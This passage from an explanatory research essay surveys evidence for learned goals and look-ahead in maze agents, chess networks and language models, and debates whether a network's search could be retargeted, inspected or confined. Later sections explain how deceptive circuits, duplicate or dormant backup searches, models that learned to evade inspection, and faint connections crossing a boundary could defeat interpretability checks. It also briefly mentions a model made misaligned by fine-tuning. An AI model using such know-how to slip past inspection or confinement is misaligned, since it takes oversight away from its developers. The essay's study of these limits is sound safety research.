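*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied such preferences in 108 maze agents and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Most agents trained on one object and then on another, and each was tested on 276 pairs of objects. In about 90 percent of the pairs held back from the fitting, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, which suggests that an agent's objective is not a single setting that new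 training overwrites. These results are better evidence about objectives than a cheese-tracking channel is, because the tests measured what agents choose when their options conflict. But the results come from behaviour and training history, so they don't show where in a network the preferences are.

### Goals in language-model agents

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a much larger agent, GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with about 20 billion parameters. They asked it to navigate grids written out as text. A nonlinear probe located the goal to within two squares on average, even on 15-by-15 grids. On 11-by-11 grids, it identified the contents of about 76 percent of squares, compared with 39 percent for a linear probe.

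Editing was much less successful. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed did not affect the model's actions. To affect them, they had to change every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. The maze agent's goal marker was easier to isolate than this model's.

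Some grids in the same study contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards it. When two paths were equally short and one contained a key, the model collected the key in 67 percent of trials. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. A probe that found only the goal in the model's instructions would therefore miss the effect of keys on its behaviour.

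Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, controlled a 32-billion-parameter coding model much more reliably. Each prompt listed two to four small programming jobs, such as checking for palindromes. They trained a mask to find attention heads whose outputs, copied from a prompt in one programming language, would make the model start the same job in another, and it selected 122 heads. In a later experiment with a broader set of 250 heads, they changed only what these heads read from the list of jobs. The model then carried out the next job from a different list about 94 percent of the time, even in another programming language.

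When the researchers prevented these 122 heads from reading the prompt, other heads carried the information instead, and the model could still do most of the jobs. Performance fell sharply only when they blocked all 250. When they instead blocked nearly all the other heads in the upper layers, the 122 preserved most of the performance. As with the cheese channels, researchers can steer the model through a small part of the network even though that part doesn't contain the whole mechanism.

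The "goal" here is also the next item on a written list. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model keeps rereading the list and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than carrying the goal forward in memory. Changing what the heads read, like moving the cheese, therefore gives the model a different job but does not change its tendency to do the listed jobs.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) draws a related distinction in a model that controls robots. One direction in the model's activations changes its encoding of a quantity's current value, such as a distance, while another steers its actions to change that quantity. The study found steering directions for all seven quantities it tested, but being able to steer a distance does not show that the model has that distance as an objective.

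Sen Sharma and colleagues came closest to finding an objective acquired in training when they studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. They used the coding heads to describe in words what the model was about to do. For a user who was fed up with their husband, the description suggested drastic action before the model began its answer, while the original model's description was more benign. The descriptions didn't always match the answers that followed, and the evidence consists of selected examples.

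## Look-ahead in a chess network and in language models

A model looks ahead if it represents a step it may take later and uses that representation to choose its current step. Search also requires it to compare alternatives by some criterion, which a model that only looks ahead may not have. The Sokoban agent both looks ahead and searches, and researchers have traced its planning in detail. In chess networks and language models, there is good evidence of look-ahead in some cases, but much less evidence of search.

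### A chess network that answers in one pass

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a hand-written program that searches future positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network alone, without the search program. This network takes one position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

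The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the board's 64 squares the way a language model treats a token, so researchers can examine each square's activations separately. At the output, a move's score depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves in the activations at those moves' squares.

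They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of play for both sides. To find puzzles that need look-ahead, they used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the player's moves in the best line a probability of more than 10 percent, or if the full network gave any of them less than 50 percent. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

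### One puzzle

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. On the third move, counting each side's turn as a move, White moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. A network that considered only the first two moves would evaluate them as losing a knight.

Jenner and colleagues made a corrupted copy of each position by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose changes that made the full network stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the weak network. They then ran the full network on the original position and replaced its activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the corrupted copy. This method, called activation patching, directly measures the effect of the swap, which attribution patching estimates.

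In this puzzle, the corrupted copy differs at h6. In an early layer, replacing the activations at h6 did the most damage, as expected. In a middle layer, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In a late layer, it was g6, where the knight lands.

The pattern held across the puzzles. In layer 10, replacing the activations at the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding the corrupted square and the first move's landing square, the most damaging of the remaining 61 squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

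### Heads that link moves, and a probe

If h4 matters for the choice of g6, some part of the network has to carry information between the two squares. Jenner and colleagues found that one attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often does this. The head has 4,096 attention entries, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the entry that links the third move's landing square to the first move's to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. One number out of about 1.5 million can therefore matter a great deal, but in most puzzles the network depended far less on this link.

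Other heads seem to compute what a future move would achieve. Each head's attention follows the moves of one type of piece, and the researchers identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could show what the rook would attack from its new square. The researchers tested this on puzzles with best lines longer than three moves. Blocking the information that these heads carried from that square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

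The third kind of evidence is a probe that scores pairs of squares. If the first move lands on square t, the probe gives each square y the score

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c,

where h is the network's activation vector at a square, and U, V and c are learned. The highest-scoring y is the predicted landing square of the third move. The probe was right 92 percent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

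All three effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In these puzzles, the single L12H12 link also mattered less than the head's other 4,095 entries. Such puzzles make up about half of the original collection but only 17 percent of the selected ones, because the filter favoured sacrifices. The researchers may therefore have found a mechanism that is partly specific to sacrifices.

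### Longer lines and a second candidate

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still predict the seventh move's landing square better than chance, though not well. L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move. It mattered most when checkmate was near, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in other positions. This looks more like a set of specialized mechanisms than one general look-ahead procedure.

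Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play at a time, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares lines. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disrupting the landing square of B's third move often made the network more likely to play A, and vice versa. When both lines suited L12H12, the head carried information along each one separately.

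This is evidence that the continuations of both moves influence the choice. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. The only comparison may be the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Cruz also accepts that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

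Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced the features behind each candidate move in a newer Leela network. They report that the pathways for different moves are highly parallel and distributed. In one position, the network gave a probability of 28.8 percent to a queen move that was immediate checkmate, but 35.8 percent to a pawn capture. They attribute the mistake to the network putting too much weight on defence around one pawn. If evaluating several moves in parallel counts as search, the search is spread widely through the network, so it is a poor candidate for confinement.

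### Solutions that the network discards

Look-ahead can find the winning move even when the network ends up playing a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the Leela chess network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

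They repeated the three tests on 8,648 of these puzzles and got similar results. The probe reached 79 percent, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. The look-ahead seemed to be working, so they looked for something that overrode it. Late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions.

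The training objective did not favor this caution in these positions. The network learns to match the results of the search program, and on these puzzles the program put an average of 93.1 percent of its weight on the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that a preference that makes sense in ordinary games carries over to positions where it is wrong. An investigator who read the winning line from the middle layers would have understood the look-ahead correctly but mispredicted the network's move.

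Sandmann and colleagues also tested how much L12H12 accounts for, using the discarded solutions that still ranked first one layer before the end and for which patching had detected look-ahead. Cutting the single link in L12H12 removed the winning move from first place in 29.9 percent of them. Even in these puzzles, chosen for signs of look-ahead, the best-localized part of the mechanism was usually not decisive on its own.

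### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing most of a line of poetry, although it writes one token at a time and could choose later. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

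Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder to break the model's activations into features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also made "like" more probable, which helped prepare for the ending. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the wording to lead up to "habit".

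The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases, often after rewriting the whole line to fit. In the carrot poem, injecting "green" worked only at the line break.

"Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, which resembles the first half of a search, but the experiments don't show that the model compared them. The model also wrote towards an injected "green" in poems where the word didn't rhyme. Any check for rhyme therefore probably happens before a word becomes the target, though a strong injection could also have overridden a later check.

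Lindsey and colleagues say they chose cases where their method succeeded. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. For the other poems, they don't know whether the model didn't plan or whether their features failed to capture the plan.

### Do other language models plan?

Later studies disagree, partly because they test for planning in different ways. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require a representation that causes a later word and also shapes the words before it. They argue that being able to decode a future word is not enough to show planning, since the next numbers from a model printing 0, 2, 4, 6 are predictable even without a plan.

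Results on this test varied across five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". The largest model correctly wrote "an" more than 80 percent of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for the planned word were active before the model wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely.

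Hanna and Ameisen tested models on rhyming couplets by changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The largest models then switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models had information about the rhyme in advance but showed little sign of using it to choose the words before the rhyme.

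Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. They steered each model from one rhyme to another by adding the average difference in activations between first lines with the two rhymes. To test whether the rest of the second line had changed to fit the new rhyme, they removed the first line and the second line's last word, then had the model fill in the missing word. It produced the new rhyme about as often as it produced the original rhyme for unsteered lines.

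This test may have been more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while testing the wording, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words themselves. But in most of Maar and colleagues' models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. Steering there may just make the model treat that word as a different one, so it doesn't show that the model has already chosen its own rhyme. The line break is a better place to look for a plan, and steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

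Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these two positions in 14 models. In the largest models of all three families they tested, probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activations at one position, in every layer, with those from a line that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model switched to that rhyme.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
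|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7 percent at the line break. Most models therefore have rhyme information there but seem to rely on the earlier rhyming word instead. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B, so their results don't conflict with Maar and colleagues' finding for that model.

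These models are much smaller than the strongest current ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so their weak results for couplets may not hold for larger models.

### Small components and known answers

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the rhyme information to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry it from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads carried changed the rhyme 57 percent of the time, which is 90 percent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. This estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. No head had a measurable effect on its own.

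In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that pass the rhyme on to later words. In four couplets, these heads accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering on the choice between two continuations. When the model planned the answer to a question, they contributed little and another head was more important, so the model doesn't seem to use a single planner for both tasks.

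These components are well localized, but they carry information about the rhyme rather than compare possible lines. Isolating them would show the target rhyme sound, but other parts of the model find words that fit it. In Gemma2 9B, ten later MLP layers do much of that work.

The researchers also knew what kind of future step to look for. The chess puzzles came with a best line, a couplet fixes where the rhyme falls and how it sounds, and "accountant" requires the article "an". In ordinary text, it is less clear what to look for. When Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the word eight tokens ahead in general text, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The models may seldom plan that far ahead in ordinary text, or they may plan something less specific than a word.

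Jenner and colleagues faced the same limit when they excluded the puzzles that Leela got wrong. On those puzzles, the network might have been looking ahead along a different line of play, but they could not have shown this without knowing which line.

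## Whether modules could confine or expose learned search

Although the researchers in the chess and language experiments knew which future step to look for, they mostly found pieces of a mechanism. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes a three-step method for making AI safe that would require finding a complete search and changing its goal.

1. Find the network's internal concept for whatever it ought to pursue, such as what the user intends.
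2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that this concept becomes its target.

If this worked, developers would set the mesa-objective directly, so it would match the objective they had chosen, though they would still have to choose a good one. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and expects developers would have to repeat the edit during training, while the search is still forming.

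The proposal assumes that the network has a usable concept of what we want. Wentworth bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that some concepts suit the world so well that very different minds will learn them. It also assumes a particular kind of search, which amounts to four claims:

- General search is useful for so many tasks that training favours it.
- Training produces one search process and reuses it.
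- The search takes its target as an input.
- An inspector can find the search and read the target.

Retargeting needs all four. Exposure needs only the last, since an inspector could also read a narrow search or one of several.

### Does training favour general search?

Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), defines general-purpose search as a process that accepts a fairly broad range of problems and returns plans that solve them. The process can use heuristics, which are shortcuts that narrow the search, instead of listing whole plans and discarding the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops looks for a gap in the calendar first, because time is scarce, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be. Starting with the calendar works equally well for planning a workout or a meeting.

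Ignoring some of a problem's constraints also produces heuristics. The route-finding algorithm A* repeatedly explores from the place n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the distance travelled so far and h estimates the distance left. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance as h. If the destination moves, the same rule supplies a new estimate, so nobody has to redesign the search.

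Wentworth expects training to favour such a process because it is compact. A solution that fixes fewer weights leaves the rest free to vary, so more weight settings implement it and training is more likely to find one. Thane Ruthenis adds in the comments that a system facing unfamiliar problems can't have memorized the answers.

Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, doubted the argument from compactness because training usually favours small weights, which is not the same as favouring short programs. He also noted that researchers could shrink the language models of the time only about twofold before performance collapsed, which suggested that most of the weights were necessary. Lucius Bushnaq, later one of the developers of parameter decomposition, replied that a network might have plenty of freedom to vary along directions that mix many weights, even if no single weight could be removed.

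Limited compute is a more serious problem for the proposal. One critic of Wentworth's proposal pointed out that a model with only 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. If it compares ten plans, or even a million, most of the work is in generating good candidates, and changing the target of the final comparison won't necessarily change which candidates the model generates. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics specialized for winning. To make it maximize its number of pawns instead, someone could keep the search but would have to replace the heuristics and recompute its endgame table.

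Wentworth replied that heuristics often depend on the environment rather than the goal, and that a general system could generate new ones by relaxing constraints. This shows that retargetable search can be efficient, but not that training will produce it instead of something faster and narrower. Evidence from trained networks suggests that narrower search is more likely. The chess network seems to have separate look-ahead mechanisms for different positions, and Gemma2 9B relied on different attention heads to plan rhymes than to plan answers. But none of those tests required one model to plan across unrelated domains, where general search would be most useful.

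### One search or several?

A search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for routes to San Francisco or Sacramento. These are smaller problems of the same kind, so the search can call itself with a new destination. Wentworth argues that this recursion favours a single process that takes its target as an input, because one general process needs less space than a separate process for every subproblem.

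Vendrov finds this argument strong for recurrent networks but not for transformers, which may need a separate copy of a subroutine at each depth where they use it, for example to answer two-step questions. A convolutional network may also need near-duplicates. Hubinger (2019) reports in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that some image classifiers recognize a dog by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combining the results.

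A language model can avoid this problem by writing down intermediate results. A commenter on *searching for searching for search* points out that the search is also much easier to identify if the model or a surrounding program compares plans in text. The commenter warns that we can't easily tell how powerful such a search will be without understanding the model's internals. A few written options might each result from a much larger internal comparison.

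Recurrence makes reuse possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the LSTM learned addition twice. The recursion argument therefore gives a reason to look for a reusable search in recurrent systems, but an investigator who finds one copy still has to check for others.

### Is the target an input?

Suppose an agent has to deliver a parcel and starts a search for the van key. If developers replaced the target of every search, the agent would stop looking for the key and might never solve any problem that required several steps. Wentworth therefore wants to change only the "outermost call", the search that pursues the overall goal, and let the searches it starts pursue their own subgoals.

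However, something has to set the target of the outermost call. It could be a single stored value, which would be easy to replace, or it could depend on many parts of the network. Wentworth's critic accepted that a trained network could have the structure the proposal needs, but expected search to play a smaller role than habits tuned to the training tasks.

Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) still has retargeting as the plan's last step, although most of the work it describes concerns natural abstractions. The disagreement continued in the discussion of the update, which ran into 2026. One commenter argued that a mind's values are spread messily across its drives, habits and principles, and that no small edit could replace them.

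The commenter imagined a person spending 50 years alone on a well-stocked island, and asked whether an edit to their brain could make them devote much of that time to one problem in number theory. With enough neuroscience, an edit might work for ten minutes, because people often take up a problem briefly without changing their lives. Over 50 years, though, the person would keep asking what was worth doing, and an edit that stopped them asking would also damage their ability to choose useful subproblems.

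Another commenter replied that people can imagine having different goals and plan for them almost as well as for their own. So the ability to plan doesn't depend on one particular goal, at least over short periods. After more thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about lasting edits for well-defined research problems, but still saw major obstacles to giving an AI human values through such edits.

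Experiments on trained networks support the short-term version. Researchers redirected the coding model and the maze agent, but did not find what makes them pursue listed jobs or marked squares. The experiments are therefore evidence that subgoals can be replaced, but not that the overall goal can be.

### Could an inspector read it?

Hubinger describes an optimistic view of inspection that doesn't depend on modules. Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, believed that researchers could translate a whole network into readable code if they were willing to study every neuron. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel. Developers could then audit a model before release and discard it if it had learned a dangerous goal. Olah expected the concepts inside networks to become clearer as models approached human ability and more alien after that.

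Gabriel Goh, one of Olah's colleagues, proposed that such a translation should be able to replace the network without lowering its accuracy. The parameter decomposition of a small language model doesn't yet meet this standard, because it loses much of what the model learned late in training.

Filan, who led the clustering experiments on image classifiers, later reviewed Hubinger's post and objected that a network's concepts may be clear but hard to recover. People understand one another's concepts, but neuroscientists can't easily read those concepts from the brain's wiring. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that a network's concepts for the things we care about could be very fuzzy. An inspector might then find the search but misread its target.

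Modules would greatly reduce the work of inspection, because an inspector could study the search without first interpreting the rest of the network. But a search may be hard to recognize even inside a module. A chess network could search over threats it has to answer rather than over moves, and an inspector looking for candidate moves would then find none.

### What a failed search for search shows

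Probes and interventions together can show that a network contains a learned search. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the network has none, because the method may not detect that form of search, or the search may run only on inputs that nobody tested.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a network contains a search. The test detects 60 percent of real searches and gives a false alarm in 2 percent of networks without one. The investigator's estimate after each result would be

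P(search | detected) = 0.6/(0.6 + 0.02) ≈ 97%,

P(search | nothing detected) = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.98) ≈ 29%.

A positive result makes it nearly certain that the search is present, but a negative result still leaves almost a one-in-three chance that it is. If the test detected 95 percent of searches, a negative result would reduce that chance to about 5 percent. Negative results are therefore useful only when researchers know that their test rarely misses a search.

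*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) raises the same problem for circuits that produce deception. Researchers can gather evidence for or against a hypothesis, but they can't easily prove that they haven't missed a circuit. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doesn't expect current research methods to produce highly reliable ways to monitor superintelligent systems.

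In the auditing game that Hubinger describes, one researcher secretly modifies a network and another has to identify the change using only interpretability tools. Repeating the game with planted searches would give an estimate of how often a test detects them. That detection rate would apply only to similar searches, and it could be far too high for a model that had learned to evade inspection.

Even a positive result doesn't show that the network has only one search, that the search controls every important decision, or that the inspector has read its target correctly.

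### Two copies of one search

Suppose a network contains two copies of a search and makes a move when

s₁ + s₂ > 0.5.

Here s₁ is 1 if the first copy recommends the move and 0 otherwise, and s₂ is defined the same way for the second copy. Both copies recommend the move.

| Copies left in place | s₁ + s₂ | Does the network make the move? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | Yes |
| Only the first | 1 | Yes |
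| Only the second | 1 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | No |

An investigator who removed one copy at a time would see no change in behaviour and might conclude that neither copy mattered. Removing both would reveal the mistake, but testing every pair quickly becomes impractical, since a network with 10,000 candidate parts has almost 50 million pairs. If there were a third copy, the investigator would have to test triples. Unlike the double-addition networks, where each circuit handled its own inputs, this network could behave the same on every input after losing either copy.

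Retargeting only one copy would also fail. If the first copy searched for moves toward a new goal while the second still used the old one, the copies would output different moves whenever the goals conflicted, and both moves would pass the threshold. Later layers would then determine which move the network made, so the edit might work in some situations and not in others.

A dormant backup would be even harder to find. If the second copy switched on only when the first was inactive, recordings of normal activity would show a single search, and removing it would activate the other. Self-repair in language models suggests that networks can compensate in roughly this way, though nobody has shown it for a complete learned search.

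### How clean is clean enough?

Whether a missed copy matters depends on what developers want to do with the search.

| Purpose | Measurement that would justify it | May a second copy go unfound? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn that a network searches | The test finds most planted searches and rarely raises an alarm in networks without one | Yes |
| Read the target | The decoded target predicts new choices better than past behaviour does | Only if it has the same target |
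| Replace the target | After the edit, the old target no longer affects any choice | No |
| Confine the search | Nothing outside the part can search, and the connection is too narrow to move the search out | No |

The most informative tests of whether an inspector has read a network's target correctly are situations where two possible goals would lead to different actions. In the mazes with red doors, an inspector who read "red" inside the network should be able to predict that the agent will walk past a blue door. Developers should also try editing the target without changing what the network perceives, which the cheese experiments did not do.

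Incomplete exposure can still be a useful warning. The summary of Robert Wiblin's July 2025 interview with Nanda suggests that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would help, if other safety methods filled the gaps. Suppose a dangerous plan involves five concepts, and researchers have an independent 81 percent chance of detecting each. They would almost always detect at least one, which might be enough to raise an alarm, but they would often misunderstand the plan because they would detect all five only 35 percent of the time.

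Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. The team stopped pursuing complete model understanding and now favours methods it can test on current models using concrete safety tasks. That work may improve warnings without showing that any part of a model is complete enough to confine.

### Testing a boundary

To test whether a part contains the whole search, developers could remove it and measure performance on tasks that require planning. If it does, performance should fall to the level of a similar network that never learned to search, while other abilities survive. Developers should then look for combinations of the remaining parts that restore planning, and briefly retrain the network. If it relearns to plan much faster than the comparison network learns from scratch, some of the search machinery was probably outside the removed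 part.

The n-cut is a poor measure of how much can cross the boundary. On a noisy connection, a signal can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

each time, where S is the variance of the signal and N the variance of the noise. One strong connection with S/N = 15 carries up to 2 bits. A hundred faint connections with S/N = 0.1 carry up to about 7 bits in total, although their combined signal is weaker. An ordinary network adds almost no noise when it runs, so even one faint connection could carry a precise number.

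Developers would therefore have to limit the connection deliberately, for example by rounding the activations that cross it, and check that the network still worked. If an agent can move in four directions, its next move takes 2 bits to encode, while a 20-step route can take 40. A connection limited to 2 bits per step could carry the next move but not the whole route at once.

Over 20 steps, however, the same connection could carry all 40 bits, and if the rest of the network had memory, it could reassemble the route. The limit therefore has to cover everything the rest of the network can accumulate across steps. Developers would also have to repeat the tests after any further training, since training could build a second search outside the boundary without sending anything across it.
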